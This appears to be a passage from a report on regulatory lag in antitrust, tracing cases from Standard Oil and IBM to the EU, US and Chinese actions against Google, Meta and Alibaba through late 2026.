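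The date of the first American complaint is disputed because the Ohio inquiry was a state matter. Counting from Congress's first vote on the issue in 1874, the first law took 13 years and control of rates took 32. The 1887 date applies only to national law, since Iowa had fixed rates by 1874, and anyone who accepts Kolko's argument would reject the 1887 law as a check on the railroads. The ban on pools and rebates could justify dating binding power to soon after 1887 instead of 1906. The date when regulation began to have an effect is the least certain, because American freight rates had been falling for decades before the commission could set them.

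## Standard Oil and the timing of antitrust cases

In June 1906 the Hepburn Act gave the American government control over railroad rates. Five months later the Justice Department sued Standard Oil, the railroads' most notorious customer, under the Sherman Act. By then the company had dominated American oil refining for about 26 years, and the Sherman Act had been law for 16.

### How Standard Oil escaped the early measures

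John D. Rockefeller and his associates founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, mostly into kerosene for lamps. It began with a tenth or less of the country's refining. By 1880, after buying many of its competitors, it had at least 80 per cent of refining capacity, according to *Technological Innovation and Monopolization* (Scherer, 2006).

Standard also paid less than its rivals to ship oil. In 1872 it joined the South Improvement Company, a scheme under which railroads would pay members a rebate even on oil that competing refiners shipped. Pennsylvania revoked the scheme's charter within months, but by then Standard had bought most of the other refineries in Cleveland. The independent refiners took their complaint to Congress in 1876 with the Hopkins bill, which failed. When the Interstate Commerce Act finally banned railroad rebates, Standard was moving much of its crude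 through its own pipelines, which the Act did not cover.

In 1882 the owners of Standard and some forty allied companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business. This "trust" got around state laws that stopped a company from owning shares in companies elsewhere. Other industries copied it, and public anger at the trusts led Congress to pass the Sherman Act in July 1890 with a single vote against it. Section 1 of the Act forbids agreements that restrain trade between states, and section 2 makes it a crime to "monopolize" any part of that trade. Congress did not define the word, though Scherer notes that it was clear from the debates that having a monopoly was not enough to break the law.

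The federal government hardly used the Act at first, filing fewer than two antitrust cases a year on average between 1890 and 1904. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the Sugar Trust keep 98 per cent of the country's sugar refining because it held that manufacturing is not commerce. Attorney General Richard Olney was pleased, and wrote that he had chosen not to prosecute under "a law I believe to be no good", as William Kovacic recounts in *Failed Expectations* (1989).

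Two years later the Court ruled that the Act did forbid separate companies to fix prices together. Businessmen concluded that they could not lawfully agree on prices with a competitor but could merge with one, and about 3,000 firms disappeared in mergers from 1897 to 1904. One of the Act's first effects was therefore to encourage monopolies. Some historians think that the businessmen and their lawyers misread the rulings, and that the government could have challenged mergers all along. If so, the delay was due more to the reluctance of officials like Olney than to the courts.

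Ohio acted before the federal government. In 1892 the state's Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust. The trustees announced that they would wind up the trust, but the same men kept control of the companies during the process. In 1899 they put the whole business under a holding company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, because New Jersey allowed one company to own shares in others.

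Standard also used cruder methods. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) cites Henry Demarest Lloyd's 1894 account of how the company bribed and intimidated witnesses, put pressure on judges and had evidence stolen or destroyed. Lloyd campaigned against Standard, but Ida Tarbell's 1903 history supports his account in outline.

Two changes under Theodore Roosevelt made a federal case possible. The Supreme Court's 1904 decision in *Northern Securities* broke up a holding company that had combined two competing railroads, so Standard's New Jersey arrangement was no longer safe. The Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency set up in 1903 to investigate large companies, spent years studying the oil business and found that Standard's refining costs were by then hardly lower than those of its larger rivals. The margin between crude and refined prices had fallen fastest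 between 1866 and 1872, before Standard had any influence on it.

The government sued on 15 November 1906 and won in the lower court in November 1909. The Supreme Court upheld the decision on 15 May 1911, though it complained of "a jungle of conflicting testimony" covering forty years. The New Jersey company had to hand the shares in its subsidiaries to its own shareholders. Scherer counts 34 resulting companies, while Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, counts 38.

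Recognition therefore took six years (1870 to 1876), decision took 14 (1876 to 1890) and enforcement took 21 (1890 to 1911). American wells produced about 9 million barrels of crude in 1876, 46 million in 1890 and 220 million in 1911. Annual output thus doubled 2.3 times between the first complaint and the first law, and 4.6 times between the first complaint and the breakup.

### Markets or the state?

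Standard's share of refining was falling well before the Supreme Court ruled.

| Year | Event | Standard's share of US refining |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | Founding | a tenth or less |
| 1880 | Dominance | at least 80% |
| 1899 | New Jersey holding company | 82% |
| 1906 | Federal suit | about 71% |
| 1911 | Breakup | 64% |
| 1920 | Successor companies combined | 50% |

The figures from 1899 on come from Crandall, except the 1906 figure, which assumes a steady decline between 1899 and 1911. The 1920 figure measures crude oil used, while the earlier ones measure capacity, so they are not strictly comparable. Standard Oil's share was about as high in 1899 as in 1880, which suggests that neither the Sherman Act nor the Ohio judgment had weakened the company. The share then fell by 1.5 percentage points a year until the breakup, and at almost exactly the same rate afterwards.

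Crandall attributes Standard's loss of market share to new oil fields. Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas, Louisiana and California produced 7 per cent of American crude in 1899 and nearly two-thirds by 1909. Standard had controlled the older fields around Pennsylvania and Ohio through its pipelines. The new fields were too large to control this way, and those near the Gulf of Mexico could ship by sea. Gulf Oil, the Texas Company and Sun Oil built their own pipelines and refineries. Demand also shifted from kerosene, where Standard was strongest, towards products where it was weaker. Its share of fuel oil sales fell from 85 per cent in 1899 to 31 per cent in 1906–11, and its share of gasoline sales fell from 85 to 66 per cent.

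Government action may have helped, though. The historian Joseph Pratt argued that Texas antitrust law kept Standard from extending its control to the Gulf fields. Crandall replies that a Texas law cannot explain why Standard also lost ground in other states, but other states were suing Standard too. A partial list includes twenty state suits against the company from 1904 to 1906, which gave it reason to be careful about buying more competitors. Nobody has measured how much difference this made, and the geography of the new fields was probably the larger cause.

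Adding up the successor companies' market shares also understates the breakup's effect, because the combined 50 per cent in 1920 was divided among separate companies. But the successors had little reason to compete at first, since they began with the same shareholders and the ten that refined oil mostly served different regions.

### Prices, shareholders and gasoline after 1911

Consumers saw no obvious benefit from the breakup. Kerosene fell from 9.5 cents a gallon in 1909 to 6 cents in 1911, but was 9 cents from 1913 to 1917. Gasoline rose from 13.4 cents in 1909 to 26 cents in 1917 as Americans bought cars and the First World War increased exports.

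To separate the breakup from these other influences, Crandall ran regressions on the yearly output and price of American crude oil from 1889 to 1917. He controlled for national income, electricity production and the new fields, and added a variable marking the years after the breakup, from 1912 on. He found that the breakup had no significant effect on the price, and that output afterward was if anything lower than expected. The test is weak because it covers only six years after the breakup, three of them in wartime, and because it uses figures for crude, which the Standard companies bought. Annual figures for gasoline and kerosene, which they sold, did not go back far enough.

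Crandall also looked at what investors thought. He estimated how Standard's shares normally moved with the stock market, and took the difference between their actual and predicted return:

excess return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe the shares' usual behaviour before the suit. The excess return was −10.9 per cent in the month of the filing, but the shares recovered half of that loss within five months. Shareholders lost about 8 per cent in total over the windows around the filing, the 1909 ruling and the 1911 ruling. The shares rose in late 1911 and rose sharply in 1912. Investors evidently did not expect the breakup to cost them much, either because the decree was mild or because Standard had little power left to lose in the growing markets.

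The best evidence that the breakup mattered is the history of thermal cracking, a process that gets far more gasoline out of each barrel of crude. William Burton of Standard Oil of Indiana invented it around 1909. His company asked headquarters in New York for $1 million to develop it, but headquarters refused because it thought the process too dangerous. The Indiana company went ahead once it was independent, and between 1913 and 1920 refiners made 91 million barrels of gasoline by Burton's method. Scherer adds that refining patents, which had not grown during Standard's dominance, increased after the breakup. The rise of the car might by itself explain the increase in patents, but it doesn't explain the refusal, because demand for gasoline was already climbing when headquarters turned Burton down.

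### The laws of 1914

In its 1911 decision the Supreme Court also announced a "rule of reason", under which the Sherman Act forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade. Critics feared that this would let judges excuse any restraint they liked. Congress responded in 1914 with two laws. The Clayton Act named specific practices that were illegal if they substantially reduced competition, including price discrimination and the purchase of a competitor's shares. The Federal Trade Commission Act created an agency that could itself order companies to stop "unfair methods of competition".

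Glaeser and Shleifer offer a reason for moving from courts to agencies. A large company facing a huge penalty in a single trial will spend heavily to corrupt or delay it. An agency that imposes many smaller requirements gives the company less to gain from any one bribe, and its specialists are harder to wear down than a local judge. This model fits the railroad commission and Standard's behaviour in court, although the Justice Department's lawsuit eventually broke the company up.

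The Clayton Act also let the government act earlier, by challenging a merger for its likely effect before a monopoly existed. Companies soon learned to buy a competitor's factories instead of its shares, and Congress did not close that loophole until 1950. Since 1976 companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and wait, so the review delays the merger instead of coming after it. A company that grows without mergers, as many technology companies have, avoids this check.

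### IBM, AT&T and Microsoft

**IBM** sold its first electronic computer in 1953 and by 1955 had 75 per cent of general-purpose installations. The Justice Department sued 14 years later, on 17 January 1969, in the last days of the Johnson administration. The trial began in 1975, took 700 days in court and produced a transcript of more than 104,000 pages. On 8 January 1982, 13 years after the suit was filed, the Reagan administration's antitrust chief, William Baxter, dropped the case as futile. By then IBM had lost the lower end of the market to makers of minicomputers, personal computers were spreading, and the company no longer sold any product it had offered in 1969. The European Commission continued its own case and in 1984 got IBM to disclose the technical information that makers of add-on equipment needed.

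The response to **AT&T** is harder to date because the government had accepted its telephone monopoly and regulated it for decades. The Justice Department first sued it for monopolization in 1913, 61 years before the suit that broke it up. A fairer starting point is 1969, when the Federal Communications Commission began to let competitors into long-distance service. The Justice Department filed the later suit five years after that, in November 1974. AT&T settled on the day Baxter dropped the IBM case, and it separated from its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. Crandall, who is sceptical of breakups, regards this breakup as the only one in his study that clearly increased competition and lowered prices, though he believes a simple rule on connecting rival networks would have done as well.

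**Microsoft** supplied the operating system for IBM's first personal computer in 1981. It was dominant by 1990 at the latest, when Windows 3.0 succeeded, and its share of desktop operating systems reached 85 to 90 per cent. After an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department sued in July 1994 and settled the same day. The settlement stopped Microsoft from charging computer makers a royalty on machines that did not contain its software, but did little about the company's other practices. In May 1998 the department sued again, mainly over Microsoft's efforts to crush the Netscape browser. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered a breakup in June 2000. An appeals court overturned the order a year later, and the parties settled in November 2001 on terms that kept the company intact. A new judge approved a final version in November 2002, long after Netscape had lost to Microsoft's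 browser.

The Xerox case was resolved more quickly. Xerox had a monopoly on plain-paper copiers from 1959, and the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint in 1973. Two years later the company settled and agreed to license its patents cheaply to anyone who asked, partly because its chairman thought the patents no longer mattered much. Within a few years Japanese firms were selling better and cheaper copiers in the United States. Scherer was the Commission's chief economist at the time and recommended the settlement, so he has an interest in its reputation, but it is not in dispute that Xerox lost its market.

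### How long antitrust cases take

Posner's *A Statistical Study of Antitrust Enforcement* (1970) is the standard count of federal antitrust cases. *Department of Justice Antitrust Enforcement, 1955-1997* (Dau-Schmidt, Gallo and colleagues, 2000) updates it and includes the length of proceedings. Most cases in such counts concern price-fixing, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to tackle a dominant firm. Suits that seek to break up a dominant firm take eight years on average, according to *Economic Theory and Judicial Process*.

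That figure is about right for the famous cases. In the six victories that Crandall lists as the best known (Standard Oil, American Tobacco, Alcoa, Paramount, United Shoe Machinery and AT&T), the decisive ruling or settlement came four to ten years after filing, with an average of seven. Adding IBM and Microsoft raises the average to 7.4 years. These are the biggest cases, so an ordinary monopoly case may well be shorter.

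The legal data firm Lex Machina found that antitrust cases of all kinds that ended between 2016 and 2018 took a median of three years to reach trial. Contested cases brought by the two federal antitrust agencies ended after a median of only 127 days, but many of these were probably merger challenges, which companies can end by abandoning the deal. The 127-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast a government could restrain an established monopoly.

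Most monopolization suits do not end in a breakup. Kovacic counted 145 federal suits from 1890 to the late 1980s, of which 34, or 23 per cent, led to substantial divestiture, meaning the firm had to give up a large part of its business. The suits came in three waves, 1904–20, 1937–56 and 1969–82, each after a period when the government had left dominant firms alone. A company that becomes dominant just after a wave ends may therefore wait decades for a suit, even if the case against it is strong.

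Crandall used a broader definition and found 423 cases that the government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Of these, 63 ended in a breakup or dissolution, but 43 of those were against conspiracies between separate businesses, including a barbers' supply association and a sardine cooperative. Another 17 undid mergers. Only three split up a single firm that had grown mainly on its own.

The effects of these cases are disputed. Crandall, who consulted for Microsoft, concludes that breakups rarely helped consumers. The economist Simcha Barkai and four co-authors studied Justice Department antitrust suits from 1971 to 2018 and found that the suits increased employment, wages and business formation. The two findings are compatible because most of those suits did not involve breaking up a giant company. There is less disagreement about timing. Although Scherer testified for the government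 against IBM and for one of Microsoft's rivals in Europe, he too thinks that most of the great cases took far too long and that the market had usually changed by the time of the judgment.

### Which date counts as the response?

If the lag is measured to the filing date, the IBM suit counts as a response after 14 years, even though it never produced an order. Filing can still have some effect. IBM's former chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., wrote that the company gave up many of its harsher tactics during the case. But the government could not have enforced those changes, and a measure of binding power should count only changes that it could enforce.

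Judgment dates mislead in other ways. Using the June 2000 judgment as the end of the Microsoft case would count a breakup that never happened, and the Ohio judgment of 1892 was final but had almost no practical effect. AT&T settled two years before it was broken up. And when a judgment comes after the market has changed, as in 1911, people may credit it with a decline that was already under way.

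The famous suit also sometimes follows an earlier one. IBM and AT&T had both settled previous antitrust suits in 1956, as Jamison (2026) notes in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*. IBM's settlement arose from its punch-card business, but it also required the company to license its computer patents and to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease. The state had binding power over IBM's computers three years after the first one went on sale, yet IBM dominated the industry for another quarter of a century. Jamison takes this as evidence that regulators address past problems rather than current ones. The case also shows why time to binding power needs to be read alongside time to effect.

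The first table below gives the dates, and the second gives the lags in calendar years. Pairs and asterisks mean the same as in the railroad table. For Standard, the first complaint could be Pennsylvania's action in 1872 instead of the Hopkins bill, and the first law could be the rebate ban of 1887. The later companies have no entry for a first law because the Sherman Act already applied to them.

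| Case | First commercial operation | First official complaint or inquiry | Dominant by | Main suit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1870 | 1876* | 1880 | 1906 | Breakup, 1911 |
| IBM (computers) | 1953 | 1969 | 1955 | 1969 | Dropped, 1982 |
| Xerox | 1959 | 1973 | 1959 | 1973 | Patent licences, 1975 |
| AT&T | 1877 | 1913 | 1913* | 1974 | Breakup, 1984 |
| Microsoft | 1981 | about 1990 | 1990* | 1998 | Settlement, 2001 |

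| Case | Dominance to suit | Suit to remedy | Time to first law | Time to binding power | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 26 | 5 | 1890*: 20 / 14 | 1911: 41 / 35 | 1913*: 43 / 37 |
| IBM (computers) | 14 | none in 13 years | – | 1956*: 3 / before any complaint | none shown |
| Xerox | 14 | 2 | – | 1975: 16 / 2 | late 1970s: about 18 / 4 |
| AT&T | 61* (5 from 1969) | 10 | – | 1914*: 37 / 1 | 1984 or later: at least 107 / 71 |
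| Microsoft | 8* | 3 | – | 1995*: 14 / 5 | none shown |

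## Internet platforms since 1998

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in September 1998, four months after the Justice Department brought its main suit against Microsoft. Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook (now Meta) went on to run the largest internet platforms. Such platforms connect groups such as shoppers and merchants, and become more useful to each group as the other grows. In 2017, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, ordered Google for the first time to change how it treated rivals. The United States won a comparable order in 2025. China fined its biggest online retailer in 2021 after investigating for less than four months, though Chinese officials had known about the conduct for years.

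### The American choice to hold back

On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which tried to open the telephone, cable and broadcasting markets to competition. The Federal Communications Commission took over 100 actions to carry it out, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). Even so, cable operators merged into a couple of national firms, and much of the old AT&T reunited. The Act's competition rules did not cover the new internet companies.

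The Act did contain a short provision about online services, now known as Section 230. In 1995 a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company therefore ran less risk if it did not moderate at all. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, whether or not it moderates. The provision also states that American policy is to keep the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". In 1997 the Clinton administration took the same position on online commerce in general and urged other governments to let the private sector lead.

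Whether these years count as lag depends on what the estimate is for. An estimate of how long the companies went unchecked should include them, since Congress's intent to leave the companies alone did not make a merchant who depended on Google in 2005 any safer. But most of these years do not belong in an estimate of how fast the American government can act, because hardly anyone in government was trying to act. Starting the count at the first official inquiry leaves most of them out without requiring a judgment about what lawmakers intended. The count still includes some deliberate inaction, because an agency can investigate and then choose not to sue.

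Section 230 also explains less of the delay than people often assume. It mainly limits lawsuits over users' posts and contains no general exemption from the Sherman Act, which the same administration used against Microsoft two years later. Brookings gives more weight to the openness of the early internet, which let newcomers like Google and Facebook reach customers without permission from an established company. Once large, they built closed systems that made it harder for later entrants to do the same.

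### Europe's case against Google Shopping

In November 2009 Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, complained to the European Commission that Google was pushing it down the search results. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 30 November 2010.

To rule against Google, the Commission had to define the markets, show that Google dominated general search, establish that it had favoured its own shopping service, and show that this could harm competition. The Commission also spent more than two years negotiating a settlement, but the talks collapsed in September 2014 after rivals objected. It found that even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. Foundem had already closed its site when the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion on 27 June 2017 and gave the company 90 days to treat rival services equally.

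Google changed its shopping results that September while it appealed. The EU's General Court upheld the main findings in 2021, and the Court of Justice did so in September 2024, almost 14 years after the inquiry opened. Google also appealed the Commission's 2018 decision on Android, its operating system for phones. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 2 July 2026, leaving a fine of €4.125 billion in place.

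The Shopping decision probably did little for competition. Google complied by letting other comparison services bid against its own for places in the shopping box at the top of the page. Rivals objected that they were now paying to place merchants' advertisements there and that few shoppers reached their sites. In July 2026, in *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission decided under a new law that Google was still ranking its own comparison-shopping services more favourably than other companies'.

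### The Digital Markets Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act on 15 December 2020, and the EU adopted it in September 2022. Under the Act, officials first identify important companies and then hold all of them to a fixed list of duties, whereas under antitrust law they study a company's conduct after the fact and decide whether it was harmful.

The Commission calls these companies "gatekeepers" and picks them mainly by size. A company normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and either annual EU sales of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion. It then has six months to comply. For example, it may not rank its own services above rivals' similar services, and it must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove that a particular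 breach harmed competition. The company must show that it complies, and the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide sales if it doesn't.

The Commission named the first six gatekeepers, including Google's parent company Alphabet, in September 2023. Their duties began on 7 March 2024, and less than three weeks later the Commission opened proceedings against Alphabet, Apple and Meta. The table compares those proceedings with three antitrust cases against Google.

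| Case | Law | Opened | Decided | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | Antitrust | Nov 2010 | June 2017 | 79 |
| Google Android | Antitrust | April 2015 | July 2018 | 39 |
| Google advertising technology | Antitrust | June 2021 | Sept 2025 | 50 |
| Apple, rules for app developers | Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 |
| Meta, use of personal data for advertising | Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 |
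| Google Search ranking | Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 |
| Google Play, rules for app developers | Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 |

The antitrust cases took 56 months on average, and those under the new law just over 20. Comparing only the two search-ranking cases, 79 months against 28, exaggerates the new law's speed because failed settlement talks made Google Shopping unusually slow. The 20-month average also excludes the time spent making the law. Duties began 39 months after the Commission proposed it, and the search-ranking decision came 67 months after the proposal, only a year less than Google Shopping took. But the EU had to legislate only once, and the same duties now apply to every gatekeeper. Rules set in advance therefore save the most time when an agency expects to bring many similar cases.

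A national government can sometimes legislate faster. Germany amended its competition law in January 2021 to let its cartel office prohibit similar conduct by the largest platforms, and the office placed Google under the new rules within a year.

So far the fines have been small for companies of this size. Apple paid €500 million and Meta €200 million. Google paid €890 million, about a quarter of one per cent of Alphabet's sales in 2025. The Commission also gave Google 60 days to end both practices, with daily penalties if it missed the deadline. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026), which gives the amount in Singapore dollars, reports that the Commission did not expect to use those penalties, since regulators praised Google's progress towards compliance. The Commission went ahead with the fine despite American threats of retaliatory tariffs.

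Makers of smaller browsers reported more downloads after phones began offering users a choice of browser under the EU's Digital Markets Act, but Google still handled roughly nine in ten European searches in 2025. The Act has also had some drawbacks for users. Apple has withheld a few features from its European customers, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, and blames the Act's requirement to open its systems to other companies.

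### The American suits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Google in June 2011, seven months after the European one began. The FTC closed its inquiry on 3 January 2013, when all five commissioners agreed not to sue over Google's treatment of rivals in its search results. Google made some voluntary promises, such as letting other websites keep their reviews out of its specialised search services. An internal report that leaked in 2015 showed that FTC staff had recommended suing over several other practices.

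The two agencies therefore examined much the same conduct at the same time and reached opposite conclusions. European law places a special responsibility on dominant companies not to distort competition, while American courts are more willing to accept a product change that improves the service. The gap between 2017 and 2025 is partly due to this disagreement about what is unlawful, so slower American procedure does not explain all of it.

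American politicians had become more hostile to the platforms by 2019, when the Justice Department, the FTC and a House committee all opened inquiries. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and the FTC sued Facebook that December. The Justice Department sued Google again in January 2023 over the tools that websites use to sell advertising space. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023 for allegedly punishing merchants who offered lower prices elsewhere. The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024 for allegedly making it hard for iPhone users to switch to other phones.

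Congress came closest to a law like Europe's in January 2022, when a Senate committee voted 16 to 6 for a bill that would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The full Senate never voted on it, much as it had never voted on the first railroad bills.

### How the markets changed before judgment

The search case concerned the contracts that made Google the default search engine on most phones and browsers. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion for that position in 2022 alone (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). Google's share of American searches rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent by 2020. Judge Amit Mehta tried the case in the autumn of 2023 and ruled on 5 August 2024 that the contracts were illegal.

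ChatGPT was less than a year old when the trial began, and no witness testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. In April 2025, the first witness at the remedies hearing put AI at the centre of the case. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), decided on 2 September, Mehta wrote that AI "changed the course of this case". He found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots for questions they once typed into a search engine, but that no existing rival had taken market share from Google.

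Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, mainly because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, because he found that a ban could cripple some of the companies it pays. For six years, however, Google may not sign exclusive contracts, and it must share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google's AI assistant, Gemini, which was not on the market when the government sued. AI made the judge more cautious about breaking Google up, but it also led him to extend the order to a market Google did not yet dominate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia settled the exact terms in a further opinion on 5 December 2025.

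Vaheesan thinks both Google judges recognised the offence but left the company able to repeat it. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, and he doubts that AI has made Google's position as precarious as Mehta suggested. In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google in April 2025. Sixteen months later, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026), she ordered Google to change how it runs its advertising auctions but did not make it sell anything.

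Changes in the market mattered even more in the case against Meta. The FTC argued that Meta had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for sharing with friends and family, by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had allowed both purchases. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, 2025).

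In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly in 2025. The statute that lets the FTC ask a court for an injunction applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC argued that it could also seek a remedy for an old violation that was still doing harm, but Boasberg replied that Congress had not written the statute that way.

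By 2025 Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. Most of the rest went to videos picked by an algorithm, much as on TikTok. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. Boasberg pointed out that he had never mentioned it in his 2021 and 2022 opinions in the case. To decide whether the apps competed, he looked at what people did when one of them became unavailable, for instance during a Meta outage in 2021 and after India banned TikTok. He concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Meta's apps. That left Meta with about 30 per cent of users' time, or 54 per cent if YouTube was excluded, and he held that neither share was enough for a monopoly.

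The FTC might have lost an earlier trial too, since Boasberg doubted its market definition from the start. But under his reading of the statute, a company can escape an injunction if its market changes while the case is in court. IBM's market also changed during its 13-year antitrust suit, but that suit ended because the government dropped it. Boasberg's rule comes from the FTC's own statute, so it does not automatically apply to Justice Department suits.

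Facebook's purchase of Instagram illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators can act most easily before they know whether they need to. The FTC could have tried to block the purchase in 2012, when intervening would have been easiest. Instagram then had about 30 million users and no revenue, so nobody could be sure that it would become a serious rival to Facebook. By 2020 its importance was obvious, but separating the two companies had become far harder.

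### Where the cases stand in late 2026

American agencies have won none and lost three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. None of the three losses is final. In the search case, the government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. Google wants the court to overturn the verdict. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

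Google and the government disagree about what the existing order requires. Google has told Judge Mehta's court that the government's proposed measures go beyond what he intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The FTC was still pursuing its appeal in the Meta case in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

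Private lawsuits add another delay. Newspapers and other websites are suing Google in New York over the same advertising practices. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they have asked the judge not to postpone their trial until Google's appeal in the government's case is over.

| Case | Start of suit or formal inquiry | Main ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
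|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Google Shopping | Nov 2010 | Fine and order, June 2017 | Final since Sept 2024 |
| EU: Google Android | April 2015 | Fine and order, July 2018 | Final since July 2026 |
| EU: Google Search and Google Play | March 2024 | Fines and orders, July 2026 | 60-day compliance period over |
| US: Google search | Oct 2020 | Illegal, Aug 2024; remedies, Sept 2025 | Both sides appealing |
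| US: Meta | Dec 2020 | Meta won, Nov 2025 | FTC appealing |
| US: Google advertising technology | Jan 2023 | Illegal, April 2025; remedies, Sept 2026 | Google appealing |
| US: Amazon | Sept 2023 | None | Awaiting trial |
| US: Apple | March 2024 | None | Awaiting trial |

The search and Meta cases each took about five years to reach a remedies decision or a final verdict in the trial court. That is faster than the eight-year average for suits to break up a dominant firm, but appeals could easily add another year or two.

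### China's crackdown

Ant Group, the payments and lending company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any company had before. The securities regulator cleared the listing on 21 October. Three days later Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, gave a speech accusing China's financial regulators of stifling innovation. On 2 November officials summoned Ma and published draft rules that would make online lenders put up more of their own money. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

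China's competition authority opened an investigation of Alibaba on 24 December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) 107 days later, on 10 April 2021. It also ordered Alibaba to stop pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites, and Alibaba accepted the decision without appealing. The European Commission took more than 20 times as long to decide the Google Shopping case, not counting appeals.

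But China had been slow to start. The Anti-Monopoly Law had been in force since 2008, so officials could have used it throughout this period. Alibaba's competitor JD.com complained about the same conduct in 2015, and the authorities accepted the complaint but imposed no penalty. An e-commerce law adopted in 2018 also restricted such pressure on merchants. For years the government had wanted its internet companies to grow, much as the United States had. In late 2020 the country's leaders changed their attitude, and the fine could follow without an election, a court ruling or approval by a second legislative chamber.

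Officials also had wide discretion. They stopped a listing they had approved less than two weeks earlier, and cited draft rules that were not yet in force. Ant could not realistically challenge the decision in court. Ant's lending was a genuine financial concern, since the company arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer credit and kept only around 2 per cent of it on its own books. Outsiders still cannot tell how much the decision owed to that risk and how much to Ma's speech. The campaign soon widened to the ride-hailing company Didi, private tutoring and the hours children could play video games.

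Investors lost heavily from this uncertainty. Alibaba's shares fell by about 80 per cent between October 2020 and October 2022. Covid lockdowns, a property slump and the threat of expulsion from American stock exchanges explain part of this fall, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects from those of the crackdown. In 2023 Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its expected value at the cancelled listing. The government seems to have decided it had gone too far. From 2022 it promised to support the platforms, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a public meeting with business leaders.

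Alibaba lost market share to competitors after the 2021 fine, but its share was already falling, as Standard Oil's was before its breakup. The authority's decision put Alibaba's share of Chinese online retail sales at about 76 per cent in 2015 and 62 per cent in 2019, so the decline after 2021 does not show that the fine worked.

### Growth, dates and lags

The table shows how large Google and Facebook were at the main dates. Revenue is for the whole year, and Google's includes the rest of Alphabet. User counts are monthly active users at the end of the year. Most of the figures come from the companies' own reports.

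| Year | Event | Google revenue ($ billion) | Facebook monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Facebook launches | 3 | about 1 million |
| 2010 | European inquiry into Google | 29 | 608 million |
| 2012 | Facebook buys Instagram; FTC about to drop its Google inquiry | 50 | 1.1 billion |
| 2017 | Google Shopping decision | 111 | 2.1 billion |
| 2020 | American suits against Google and Facebook | 183 | 2.8 billion |
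| 2024 | Digital Markets Act duties begin; American search ruling | 350 | over 3 billion |
| 2025 | American search remedies; Meta's win | 403 | over 3 billion |

Facebook's 2012 prospectus reported $764 million in advertising revenue for 2009, but Boasberg's ruling puts it at $80 million. The ruling's figure is probably a slip, and using it would overstate Meta's growth since 2009 by more than three doublings.

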